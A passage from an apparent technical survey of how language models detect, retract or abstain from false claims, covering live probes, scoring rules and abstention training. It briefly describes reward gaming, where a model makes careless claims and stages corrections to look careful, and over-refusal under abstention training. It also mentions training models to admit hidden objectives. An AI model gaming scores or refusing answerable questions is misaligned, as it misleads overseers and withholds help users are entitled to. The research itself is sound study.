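where hᵢ is the token's activation in a layer near the end of the model and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because the mistake may be in only one of them. In "born in 2002", for instance, perhaps only the last two digits are wrong.

The probe uses activations that the model has already computed, so it adds almost no delay. A score for "Bergen" would be available before the model started the next sentence. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. Adding small trainable components to the model's layers raised the AUC to 0.90, but unlike the linear probe, these components can alter the model's answers, so their training includes a penalty to limit the change.

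An AUC of 0.87 is also well above the 0.58 to 0.68 that Llama models achieved when asked about sentences from long answers. The two tests use different units, entities and sentences, but the large gap suggests that activations contain information about errors that asking the models doesn't reveal. Probes trained only on short answers performed worse on long ones, so Yang and Jia's probe should be applied to biographies with caution.

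The labels are a weak point. Claude searched the web for each entity and marked it as supported or not, and a human checker agreed in 84% of 50 cases. In a separate test on altered Wikipedia passages, the procedure caught 80.6% of planted errors and wrongly marked 15.8% of unchanged entities as hallucinated. At those rates, in an answer with 3 false and 17 true entities, it would mark about 2.4 of the false ones and 2.7 of the true ones as hallucinated. The AUC measures agreement with such labels, so it may not reflect how well the probe identifies false entities. Entities with too little evidence to judge were also labeled hallucinated, so the probe may partly detect obscurity.

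Looking for entities also misses some false claims. "She was the first to map the reefs" could be false without containing a false name or date, and no detector can judge the claim until enough of the sentence has been written. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) examines only individual tokens for the same reason, but replaces the linear probe with a small neural network that can detect more complicated patterns.

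Other detectors are separate models. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained detectors with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to score each token of a mathematical solution. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were between about 60% and 69% on solutions that contained errors. In solutions without errors, the detectors left 89% to 99% of tokens unmarked. Even at the best of these rates, a detector would wrongly mark about four tokens in a 300-token solution, and one mark is enough to interrupt a model. Min and colleagues intended the detectors mainly for checking finished text.

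In long chains of reasoning, the whole line of thought may be in doubt. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines judgements of individual steps into a running signal for everything written so far. Such a signal could show that an answer has gone wrong without identifying which sentence to withdraw.

Some systems act on a detector's output before the model continues. *Token-Guard* (Zhu, Rong and Luo, 2026) checks each reasoning step, discards fragments with a high risk score and generates new ones. *HALMES* (2026), for models that describe images, checks for warning patterns in attention just before a noun appears. When it finds one, it switches to a decoding method that picks tokens by contrasting two sets of probabilities. Both methods aim to keep false text from reaching the reader, so neither needs a retraction.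 The demonstration in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* makes the system abstain when the risk is high, although the same score could trigger a "Wait" or a flag instead.

Checking each sentence against outside sources takes longer because one sentence can contain dozens of claims, and each may need several searches. *StepWrite* (2025), a system for writing by voice, has an easier task because it checks a draft only against what the user has told it. By default, it checks and rewrites the draft up to ten times, which added no more than seven seconds for short texts. That delay may be acceptable for an email the user is waiting to review, but a similar pause after every sentence would make a streamed biography very slow.

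### Passing the answer to a second model

A second model can both detect an error and write the correction. In *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses*, a small model with at most 30 million parameters runs on a device such as a watch and writes the first four to eight words of the answer. A larger model on a remote server then continues the answer. Its prompt has to include an instruction to continue the text, because the model would otherwise reply to the opening as if it were a message. The larger model writes a "Correction:" sentence only when it judges the opening to be wrong or unhelpful.

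The larger model needed to correct between 3.7% and 8.4% of openings. This range excludes false openings that the model accepted and continued, and it includes incoherent openings, so it isn't a rate of factual error.

The small model produces four words in 55 milliseconds on a cheap circuit board. People read about four words a second, so an opening of four to eight words covers one or two seconds of waiting for the server. The speed depends on showing the user unchecked text.

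In a study with 15 participants, people strongly preferred corrections that moved smoothly to the right answer, or made a joke of the mistake, over explicit ones. The sample is small, and people may not prefer the corrections that inform them best. A smooth correction can leave the reader unsure whether the first statement still holds. The system's designers recommend explicit correction where the information matters most.

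Tsui suggests that passing text between models could reduce the blind spot, since an error in one model's answer becomes part of another model's input. The benefit probably depends on what information the second model has. When Tsui gave models their own errors in a user's message, they corrected at most 10.8% of them. A larger model, or one that can search, might have the information about Brandvik that the first one lacked.

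### What a false alarm costs

Theron inserted the same ratings after correct steps in error-free solutions to measure the harm from misplaced doubt. With the instruction to re-examine, a 10% rating lowered Llama's share of right answers from 76.2% to 53.4%. Llama used backtracking language in 92% of these continuations, almost exactly as often as after wrong steps.

An intervention is worthwhile only if its gains at real errors outweigh these losses. If π is the detector's precision, the share of its alarms that concern real errors, the average change per alarm is

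π × gain − (1 − π) × loss

This is positive when π is greater than loss / (gain + loss), which Theron calls the break-even precision. The gains and losses in the table are in percentage points and compare a 10% rating with a 95% one.

| Model | Instruction to re-examine | Gain after a wrong step | Loss after a correct step | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 6.3 | 3.5 | 35.8% |
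| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 15.0 | 5.8 | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 10.2 | 13.0 | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 15.9 | 22.8 | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | No | 3.7 | 7.6 | 67.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 2.5 | 11.0 | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 | No | 22.5 | 18.1 | 44.6% |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 35.0 | 9.1 | 20.5% |

A detector that is right a third of the time could help Qwen if the prompt includes the instruction, but it would harm Mistral. The Phi-4 figures are less certain because they come from only 18 error-free solutions, and Phi-4's loss with the instruction could be due to chance. The "Wait" sentence repaired the most errors, but Theron didn't insert it after correct steps, so its effect on correct solutions wasn't measured.

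False alarms also accumulate over a long answer. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, a solution with five correct steps before its first error has a 22.6% chance of at least one false alarm in those steps. Theron counts this as a further 22.6-point loss in right answers, which is too pessimistic, since most of Llama's solutions stayed correct after a false alarm. If each alarm lowered accuracy by 13 to 23 points, the expected loss would be roughly 3 to 5 points.

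In factual answers, as with unprompted retraction, false alarms lower precision most when most of the claims are true. Let r be retraction recall and f the share of true claims that a system withdraws. On a balanced test, precision is r / (r + f). For Yang and Jia's gated steering, with r = 0.74 and precision of 0.81,

f = 0.74 × (1 − 0.81) / 0.81 ≈ 0.17

(The unrounded figures give 0.18.) Now suppose that the software applies gated steering to each claim in a biography of Brandvik with 3 false and 17 true claims, and that both rates carry over from one-name answers. The expected numbers are:

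- proper retractions: 3 × 0.74 ≈ 2.2
- mistaken retractions: 17 × 0.17 ≈ 2.9

Precision is then 2.2 / (2.2 + 2.9), or about 43%, although neither the probe nor the model has become worse. About 95% of the remaining claims would be true, up from 85%, but the reader would lose about three true facts. In a biography with 20 claims, all true, the chance of at least one mistaken retraction would be about 98% if the alarms were independent.

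It is probably optimistic to assume that the rates carry over. Yang and Jia's test included only wrong answers that Llama could refute, and many errors about an obscure biologist wouldn't meet that condition. A probe trained on questions about birthplaces might also do worse on claims about careers or publications.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more errors. The table estimates this trade-off for a live detector with an AUC of 0.87 checking the same 20-claim biography. The estimates assume that each claim contains one entity and that scores for true and false entities follow bell curves of equal width.

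| True claims flagged | False claims flagged | Correct alarms per answer | False alarms per answer | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 74% | 2.2 | 2.9 | 43% |
| 5% | 48% | 1.4 | 0.9 | 63% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 80% |

To reach 80% precision, the detector has to miss about three quarters of the false claims. The right setting depends on whether the model retracts or flags a claim after an alarm. A mistaken retraction states that a true claim is false, and every later sentence depends on that statement. If the model also offers a correction, it will replace the true claim with a false one. A mistaken flag does less harm, since "I am not certain of that birthplace" can be reasonable even when the birthplace is correct. At 43% precision, flagging every claim that triggers an alarm would be defensible, but retracting them all would be wrong more often than right.

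### Which methods need to know where the error is

Ungated steering and the 10% rating both depend on someone else having found the error, because they push the model to reject what it has just written, and it often does so even when the answer was correct. Theron's "Wait" sentence has the same requirement because it names the faulty step. In the experiments, the error's location came from an answer key or from Claude Opus 5.5, which judged each solution against the reference answer. Software that handles real questions has no answer key and no judge with a reference answer.

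Gated steering and live detectors make their own estimate of where the false claim is. Their usefulness is limited by the detector's precision at the error rate of ordinary answers, and a good model's error rate on familiar subjects is much lower than 50%. The second model also makes its own estimate, and only this method can add knowledge the first model doesn't have.

Software can insert the word "is" without first locating an error, because the word doesn't indicate whether the name is right. A bare "Wait" comes close to being this neutral, and software could insert it after every sentence or at the end of a paragraph. But the word suggests that something is wrong, and Tsui placed it only after known errors, so it may not work as a simple invitation to check. If models withdraw many true claims when "Wait" follows them, it needs an error detector as much as the low confidence rating does.

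## Training models to take back false claims

Inserting words, steering and using a second model all leave the original model unchanged. Training could make the model retract false claims without such help, but the example answers that developers normally use for fine-tuning rarely show an assistant retracting anything.

### Correction markers in training data

Tsui counted correction markers, such as "Wait", "But", "However", "No", "Hold on" and "Hmm", in eight public sets of training answers. In five ordinary fine-tuning sets, the median answer contained none, and 99% of answers contained at most two. The median answer contained 30 in Mixture-of-Thoughts and 170 in OpenThoughts3, two large sets generated by reasoning models.

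This difference could explain why ordinary models retract so little, but the counts alone aren't enough to show that. The counts are totals per answer, and reasoning traces are usually much longer than ordinary answers. "But" and "However" also often appear in sentences that don't correct anything, and even "Wait" doesn't guarantee a useful check. *Artificial Epanorthosis* cites work by Huang and colleagues in which models that revised without outside information sometimes made their answers worse. Models trained on reasoning traces also practise other skills besides correction, such as working through a problem in small steps.

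To test the explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. The training data was 5,306 traces from Mixture-of-Thoughts, each no longer than 1,024 tokens. This fine-tuning reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. DeepSeek had already trained a model from the same family on 600,000 reasoning traces, starting from Llama's base version instead of its chat version. The table shows how often each model reached the right final answer.

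| Question set | Position of the error | Original chat model | After 5,306 traces | After 600,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | User's turn | 79.7% | 67.8% | 90.6% |
| Trivial questions | Model's turn | 13.6% | 61.9% | 46.2% |
| School mathematics | User's turn | 65.2% | 55.6% | 69.2% |
| School mathematics | Model's turn | 1.9% | 36.3% | 59.9% |
| Harder mathematics | User's turn | 18.1% | 29.5% | 49.1% |
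| Harder mathematics | Model's turn | 2.0% | 23.2% | 48.9% |

The large gains in the model's own turn account for only part of the fall in the blind spot. On two of the three sets, the fine-tuned model became worse at handling errors in the user's turn, which also lowers the ratio. If its score in the user's turn had stayed the same, its blind spot on school mathematics would be 44% instead of 35%.

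Training this 8-billion-parameter model on the 600,000 traces cut its average blind spot by about 77%, hardly more than training on the 5,306 examples did, but it led to many more right answers in mathematics. A few thousand examples may be enough to change how a model responds to its own errors, but learning to fix them takes much more training.

Over 98% of the 5,306 traces were not about mathematics, because the length limit removed most of the mathematical ones. The model therefore learned something more general than how to solve these problems. Tsui attributes much of the improvement to the corrections in the traces, although solutions without corrections also often worked through wrong multiple-choice options and eliminated them.

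The experiment shows that such traces can reduce the blind spot, but not that their absence caused it. Like the test of "Wait", it included no correct answers, so it could not test whether the model would wrongly abandon them.

### What one training example contains

A developer can also write examples that teach retraction directly. Each example needs a false claim that the model tends to make. The developer can find such claims by sampling the model's answers and checking them.

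| Part of the example | Text | Counts towards the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Write a short biography of Ilse Brandvik. | No |
| True opening | Ilse Brandvik (1921–1994) was a Norwegian marine biologist. | Yes |
| False claim | She was born in Bergen. | No |
| Retraction | That birthplace is wrong: | Yes |
| Corrected continuation | she came from Tromsø. She studied in Oslo and later mapped cold-water coral reefs. | Yes |

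The loss is the quantity that training reduces. In ordinary fine-tuning, it falls as the model gives more probability to each token of the example answer, so the model would practise writing "Bergen" as well as withdrawing it. Masking prevents this:

loss = −Σₜ mₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here mₜ is 0 for the tokens of the false claim and 1 for the rest of the answer. The false claim stays in the input, so the model still learns what should come after it.

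The training set also needs examples in which the answer makes a true claim and doesn't retract it, or the model could learn to retract whatever it writes. If the model has no information about Brandvik's birthplace, training it to write "Tromsø" as the correction may teach it to name a city confidently without any basis. An example that ends the sentence at "wrong" avoids this.

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* used a very similar method and got poor results. Three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters learned to multiply four-digit numbers and solve small sudoku puzzles. In the training data, 80% of the worked solutions were correct and 20% had one to four inserted errors. Each inserted error was masked and was followed by the words "AH! I MADE A MISTAKE" and then the right step. Accuracy on multiplication was less than 5 percentage points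 higher than with training on correct solutions only. On sudoku, it was roughly 10 points higher for two models and no higher for the third.

The models had learned to recognise inserted errors, but much of that skill didn't carry over to natural ones. On sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of errors that came from a version of the model trained on correct solutions. It did better on multiplication, where it recognised 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40% of them. When it failed to correct an error, it wrote the same error again a quarter of the time.

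Each inserted error was realistic on its own. In multiplication, 10,000 samples from the error generator reproduced at least 95% of a set of natural errors token for token. But the generator placed errors at random, whereas a model makes a particular error where its own calculation goes wrong, and the same calculation may then lead it to accept the result. A developer writing biography examples should therefore use the model's own false claims, in the answers where it made them, instead of swapping cities at random.

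### Fine-tuning on short factual answers

Yang and Jia trained models mostly on the models' own answers. They added "is not the correct answer" after each wrong name and "is the correct answer" after each right one. They then used LoRA to fine-tune Llama3.1-8B on 1,934 birthplace examples or 1,550 parent examples.

| Questions | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
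| Profession and birthplace | 25.8% | 84.5% | 90.1% | 78.2% |
| Parent | 14.8% | 90.3% | 77.2% | 89.9% |

Judging by these figures, the trained model withdrew about 142 of 601 correct answers to the birthplace questions, compared with 17 before training, but it was much better at telling right names from wrong ones.

Yang and Jia argue that training changed the model's internal belief and not just the form of its replies. The truth probes they had trained on the original model separated right answers from wrong ones better in the fine-tuned model. The original steering directions also still worked. Steering towards "false" made the fine-tuned model retract every wrong answer and nearly every correct one, while steering towards "true" cut the share of wrong answers it retracted to 28% on the birthplace questions and 58% on the parent questions.

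The probes may still be detecting an upcoming retraction instead of a belief, since they read the activations just before the trained model writes "is" or "is not". Either way, the model must have used some information about whether the name was right, because learning a fixed phrase could not have improved its results on the test questions.

The test questions came from the same collections as the training questions, and every answer was a single name. The model also learned to give a verdict after each name, which would be too disruptive in a biography with 20 claims. A useful version would have to flag only the doubtful claims, and high recall on one-name answers doesn't guarantee that it could.

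A developer of companion chatbots reported informally that this kind of training worked in conversation. The chatbots, which used models such as Google's T5-11B, sometimes invited users to go bowling or claimed to know their friends, and kept up the story when users questioned it. The developer fine-tuned the model on examples in which it apologised, said "I misspoke" and explained that it was an AI, and reported that it then corrected such remarks immediately. This is an anecdote without measurements. Falsehoods of this kind are also much easier to recognise than a wrong birthplace, because they involve things a chatbot cannot do, such as bowling.

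### Mistakes in the pretraining data

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether models should be taught to make corrections during pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text and gains most of its abilities. They trained small models from scratch on computer-generated school mathematics problems, where each step of the solution works out one quantity from others. Models typically go wrong on these problems by starting on a quantity before they have the values it depends on. The researchers inserted such false starts into some of the training data, each followed by a special token meaning "go back" and then the right step.

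Inserting false starts into the training data at a rate of 50% raised accuracy on the hardest problems in one of the sets from 78% to 94%. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the one with false starts scored higher even though it trained on fewer problems. The false starts also didn't lead the models to make frequent mistakes. At an insertion rate of 20%, models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average.

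Masking the false starts changed accuracy, averaged over all the tests, by at most 0.2 percentage points at each rate. Ye and colleagues point out that a step can have many possible errors, so each is unlikely and the right step can remain the most probable. That reasoning may not apply to facts. If every training example about Brandvik first makes the same error, placing her in Bergen, training without masking would make Bergen the most probable city.

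Adding the same data after pretraining was much less effective. When Ye and colleagues pretrained a model on correct solutions and then used LoRA to train it on solutions with false starts, accuracy didn't improve significantly. Full fine-tuning worked, but it needed about as much data as pretraining. They conclude that it is easy to teach a pretrained model to detect errors, but not to teach it to correct them.

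Fine-tuning could have activated an ability that Llama already had, which may explain why LoRA and a few thousand examples had a large effect on it despite this result. Llama's pretraining text must have included some corrections, and adding "Wait" improves its answers without any training. Ye and colleagues pretrained their models without any corrections. Yang and Jia also asked only for a verdict on the name, which requires detecting an error but not correcting it.

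It is harder to explain why inserted errors worked here but failed in the multiplication and sudoku experiment. One difference is the amount of training. Another is that a model can tell that a quantity can't be calculated yet by looking back at what it has already worked out, while checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it. This second explanation is incomplete, because a sudoku move is also easy to check. The success here gives little reason to expect the same for biographies, because nothing earlier in the text shows that "Bergen" is wrong.

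### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it writes itself, so developers don't have to guess which false claims it tends to make. According to *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, this may be why reinforcement learning has been unusually effective at teaching models to correct themselves.

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reviews several such methods. SCoRe (Kumar and colleagues, 2024) trains a model over more than one turn. S²R (Ma and colleagues, 2025) has two stages and separates checking from correcting. According to the review, S²R demonstrated that reinforcement learning, not supervised fine-tuning, makes self-correction usable. That conclusion is too strong given the fine-tuning results with Llama, although those come from narrow tests. SCoRe's multi-turn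 setting is closer to prompted self-correction than to retraction. Yang and Jia mention one method aimed at spontaneous correction, from *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), and describe its training as elaborate.

None of these methods can reinforce a retraction unless the model sometimes writes one. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) describes this problem in models that answer questions about images. The model writes a response, a special token that starts the correction, and a second response, all within one answer. It rarely changes a wrong response to a right one, or a right one to a wrong one, because it usually keeps its first response. Prompting the model to correct itself does little to change this. The paper proposes training the model on pairs of its own responses, so that there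 are enough examples of a wrong response followed by a right one.

Examples of proper retractions can be scarce. Suppose a model makes a false claim in 20% of its biographies and retracts 3% of those claims. Only 0.6% of its biographies then contain a proper retraction. If training samples 16 answers to a prompt and compares their scores, there is roughly a 9% chance that at least one contains a retraction to reward.

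*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) avoids waiting for rare examples by training on preferences between two continuations. The model has just written a wrong step. One continuation, c, addresses the error, and the other, s, is the next wrong step that the model would write if it left the error uncorrected. In the usual form of this method, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β [log π(c)/π₀(c) − log π(s)/π₀(s)])

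where π(c) and π(s) are the probabilities of the two continuations after the wrong step, π₀ gives the same probabilities in a frozen copy of the model, σ is the same function as in the live probes, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. Training raises the probability of c relative to s. In the biography, c would be "That birthplace is wrong" and s would be the sentence about a childhood beside Bergen harbour. The false claim belongs to the text that both continuations start from, so this loss doesn't train the model to write it. But someone still has to identify the wrong step before training can begin.

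### How to score an answer that contains a retraction

Reinforcement learning on factual answers needs a scorer, and many scorers split an answer into claims and check each one. That procedure can go wrong when the answer takes a claim back. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used the following reward for long answers:

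reward = f − 0.2 × (format penalty) − 0.2 × (penalty for saying too little)

A language model judge sets f to 1 if every claim in the answer has support and to 0 otherwise. If the judge counts a withdrawn claim like any other, f is 0 once the model writes "Bergen". Retracting the claim can't raise f, so training on f doesn't reward retraction and strongly favors answers that don't mention a birthplace.

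Wang and colleagues suspect that this kind of counting worsened some of their results when they scored hidden reasoning. Checking every claim in the reasoning improved results on questions about a supplied document but worsened them on open-domain questions. They suggest the judge may have treated tentative or self-corrected steps as final claims. A model that considered Bergen, rejected it and settled on Tromsø would then score worse than one that never considered Bergen. They didn't test this explanation separately. The gain on documents doesn't rule it out, since a model that can look up the answer has less reason to try out wrong ones.

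The scoring rule makes a large difference even in a very short answer. Suppose a biography correctly gives Brandvik's profession and her work on reefs, and may also give a birthplace. The table compares four rules. The first two count every claim in the answer, and the third counts only claims the answer has not withdrawn. The fourth is an illustrative points rule. An answer gains 1 point for each true claim that stands and loses 1 for each false one that stands. It loses half a point in total for each false claim it withdraws and 1 point for each true claim it withdraws. None of the rules counts "That birthplace is wrong" as a separate claim.

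| What the answer does about the birthplace | All claims true? | True share of all claims | True share of standing claims | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives Tromsø | 1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| Leaves it out | 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 |
| Gives Bergen | 0 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 |
| Gives Bergen, then retracts it | 0 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 1.5 |
| Gives Bergen, then corrects it to Tromsø | 0 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 2.5 |
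| Gives Tromsø, then wrongly retracts it | 1 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 1 |

Under the first two rules, the score doesn't rise when the model retracts Bergen or fall when it wrongly retracts Tromsø. Counting only the standing claims rewards retracting Bergen, but it also gives a perfect score to an answer that guesses and retracts. A model could learn to make careless claims and withdraw them, or to stage a correction to look careful. The points rule removes both incentives in this example, because a true claim made at the start always scores best and a false claim still loses points after it is withdrawn.

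The penalties also determine how sure a model should be that a claim is false before retracting it. Let p be the probability that the birthplace it has just written is false. Leaving the claim in place scores an average of (1 − p) − p points, and retracting it scores an average of −0.5p − (1 − p). Retracting is better only when p is above 80%. If the penalty for a standing false claim were 3 points instead of 1, the threshold would fall to 44%, and the model would withdraw more true claims along with the false ones.

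Even a sensible score can reinforce the error that came before a good retraction. Wang and colleagues use a variant of GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers and makes those scoring above the group's average more likely. If the answer that gives Bergen and then corrects it to Tromsø scores 2.5 and the others score 1 or 2, training makes all of that answer more likely, including "Bergen". Atmakuru and Goyal found this kind of effect with false facts in hidden reasoning. Leaving the withdrawn claim out of the update, as masking does in fine-tuning, might prevent this. Another option is to score the decision to retract separately, as Prasad and colleagues do.

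### Training models to delete

If the model deletes a false claim instead of retracting it, a judge that sees only the finished text can't misread the claim, because it no longer appears. But that judge also can't penalize the model for guessing and then deleting the guess, so a developer might want to add a penalty for deletions as well.

With the backspace and reset tokens described earlier, the model itself triggers deletions. Ye and colleagues used a probe instead, in a method they call "retry upon regret". After each sentence, the probe checked whether the model had started on a quantity that could not yet be computed. If so, the software cut the text back to the end of the previous sentence and had the model generate again from there, up to ten times per solution.

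Deleting text that a probe flagged as mistaken and drawing again raised accuracy on the hardest problems in one set from 78% to only 80%, while pretraining on false starts raised it to 95%. The probe was 99% accurate overall but recognised only about 60% of the actual mistakes, which were a small part of what it judged. A perfect detector gave much better results. Drawing again can also repeat the mistake. A model that gives Bergen a probability of 70% will probably write Bergen again, and the deleted text is no longer in the input to make a repeat less likely. With the reset token of Zhang and colleagues, that text stays in the input.

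Diffusion models can revise a word without deleting everything after it. In one common design, the text starts as a row of blanks, or masks, and the model fills in several at a time. *BackPlay* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small component that scores how likely each visible token is to be right. Every few steps, the software turns the lowest-scoring tokens back into masks if their scores are low enough, and the model fills them in again. A short list of recently masked positions stops it from revising the same word repeatedly.

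A model filling in a biography might write "Bergen" when most of the text is still blank and the word is plausible, then later add "her native Tromsø", which conflicts with it. Liu and colleagues train the scoring component for such conflicts by taking tokens that the model predicted from sparse text and placing them in fuller text. The model that fills in the text stays frozen, so the component learns from the errors of the same model it will later work with. An earlier method, RemeDi, used random tokens as errors, which resemble a model's own mistakes much less.

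*BackPlay* improved the balance between speed and quality in mathematics and programming. Its training, however, labels tokens as right or wrong by whether they match the reference text, not by whether they are true. If the rest of the biography fitted Bergen just as well, the component might leave the city unmasked.

### Admissions after the answer

A model can also finish its answer and then report what was wrong with it. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trains models to do this with two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model answers a school-level factual question correctly or falsely. The training uses only questions the model can answer. The user then asks something like "Is your last response correct?", and the model truthfully says whether it was. Admitting factual errors is practice for the wider aim of getting models to report hidden objectives.

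The training uses only questions where the model has the information it needs to judge its answer. It therefore covers the easier cases and leaves out those where missing knowledge limits correction. The model can't check a guess about an obscure biologist, for example, so it would need to flag the guess instead of admitting to a false claim.

OpenAI has tested a related method called "confessions". After its main answer, the model is asked for a separate report on where that answer fell short, and training rewards the report only for its honesty. Admitting an error can't lower the answer's score, so the method removes the incentive to hide errors, but it also gives the model no direct reason to fix the answer.

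With both methods, the model admits a false claim only when asked, so neither produces a retraction in the strict sense. An operator could ask automatically after every answer and show the reader the result. Training the model to retract a claim would require examples that leave out the question and put the admission in the answer itself, preferably right after the false claim and before the sentence about Bergen harbour.

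## What abstention training teaches a model to do

Abstention training mostly gives a model practice at declining before it makes a claim, whereas a confession comes afterward. Methods differ in exactly when the model decides to decline, which one example can illustrate. Suppose a user asks "Where was Ilse Brandvik born?", the correct answer is Tromsø, and the model says Bergen when researchers test it.

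### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

An ordinary fine-tuning example pairs the question with "Tromsø", whether or not the model has that information. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argue that such examples teach a model to guess. They had the model answer each training question once and separated the questions it got wrong from the rest. For the questions it got wrong, they tried two kinds of example, called replacement and padding.

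| Training example | Target text | Where the doubt appears |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | "Tromsø." | Nowhere |
| Replacement | "I don't know." | In place of the claim |
| Padding | "Tromsø.", then a fixed question asking whether the model is sure, then "I am unsure." | After the claim, in reply to the question |

The main method was padding. At test time, the model gave its answer, the software added the fixed question and the words "I am", and the model finished the sentence. Any doubt therefore came after the claim, but only because the software prompted for it. The training examples also contain the dataset's correct answer instead of the model's own mistake, so "I am unsure" follows the correct "Tromsø", never the mistaken "Bergen". A model could learn to write "I am unsure" from the question alone, by recognising the kind of question it tends to get wrong.

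The results, on LLaMA models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, were mixed. The metric was average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. On exam subjects outside the training data, LLaMA-13B scored 77.4% with padding and 67.4% with ordinary fine-tuning. On facts from unfamiliar domains, LLaMA-7B did worse with padding, scoring 74.6% compared with 78.1%.

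Later studies often replace the original responses with ones that decline to answer, sometimes still calling the method R-Tuning. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced only 2.5% of the responses in a fine-tuning set with varied ways of declining and left the prompts unchanged. Four open models then declined more of the questions that have no reliable answer. The effect was larger when the researchers chose the examples by their estimated influence on abstention than when they chose them at random. Deleting the same examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects.

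Researchers disagree about how far abstention training generalises. The R-Tuning paper describes refusal as a skill that carries over between tasks, but a survey by Wen and colleagues cites work by Feng and colleagues in which the skill transferred poorly to other domains and models. The survey also cites two studies in which fine-tuned models refused too many questions.

### Rewarding a refusal

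Developers can also use reinforcement learning and score refusals directly. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave each response +1 if it was correct, 0 if it declined to answer and −1 if it was wrong. A guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) on average, so guessing beats declining only when p is above 50%.

The training method is again GRPO. Suppose the model answers the Brandvik question 16 times, 12 times with "Bergen" and 4 times with "I don't know". The average score is −0.75, so "I don't know" is above average and becomes more likely. If the 12 answers had been "Tromsø", the average would be +0.75 and "I don't know" would become less likely. With a reward that gives −1 to everything except a correct answer, "Bergen" and "I don't know" score the same. Under that reward, abstention fell almost to zero during training.

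The table shows average results for Llama3.1-8B on four sets of factual questions, answered without access to documents. The last column is the remainder after subtracting correct and wrong answers.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| Replacement with "I don't know" | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
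| Reinforcement learning, accuracy only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Replacement and TruthRL led to similar numbers of refusals, but TruthRL's were more often on questions the model would otherwise have answered wrongly. Compared with prompting, TruthRL reduced wrong answers by 32.6 percentage points and correct answers by only 1.1, while replacement reduced correct answers by 12.2 points.

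Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to decline questions that have no definite answer, such as a problem that asks for x² + y without defining y. The model reasons first, then answers "I don't know" and explains what is missing. It earns 0.3 points for declining such a question and another 0.7 for a correct explanation. It loses a point for declining a question that has an answer.

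The question about Brandvik's birthplace has an answer, so under this scheme the model would lose a point for abstaining. The next table compares the scores for that question, excluding points for formatting. The row for Wang and colleagues shows their scores for short questions.

| Training | "Tromsø" | "Bergen" | "I don't know" | When guessing scores better than declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
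| Accuracy only | 1 | −1 | −1 | Whenever there is any chance of being right |
| TruthRL | 1 | −1 | 0 | Above a 50% chance of being right |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | Above a 10% chance |
| Abstain-R1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Always |

Abstain-R1's training therefore teaches the model to abstain when a question is defective, not when the model lacks the information to answer it. On the researchers' own test, refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, and correct explanations from 0.6% to 55.1%.

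Liang and colleagues say the model kept its ability to answer other questions, since its accuracy on them rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. But when they left the unanswerable questions out of training, accuracy reached 67.5% and mistaken refusals fell from 20.4% with the full method to 0.5%. Learning to decline thus reduced the accuracy gain from training by about ten points. Removing the penalty for declining answerable questions raised mistaken refusals to 36.2%. The researchers also note that it's unclear whether the behaviour transfers to more open-ended tasks.

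### Withholding a finished answer

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes leaving abstention out of training. The method first trains a model for accuracy only, so "I don't know" earns the same reward as a wrong answer such as "Bergen". The model still writes "Bergen", but a separate confidence estimator then scores each finished answer, and the software withholds those below a threshold. Because this decision comes after the whole answer, the estimator can take the claim itself into account.

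To compare this with abstention training, they separate coverage c, the share of questions answered, from risk r, the share of those answers that are wrong. A method can lower risk at a given coverage by answering better or by choosing better which answers to withhold:

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

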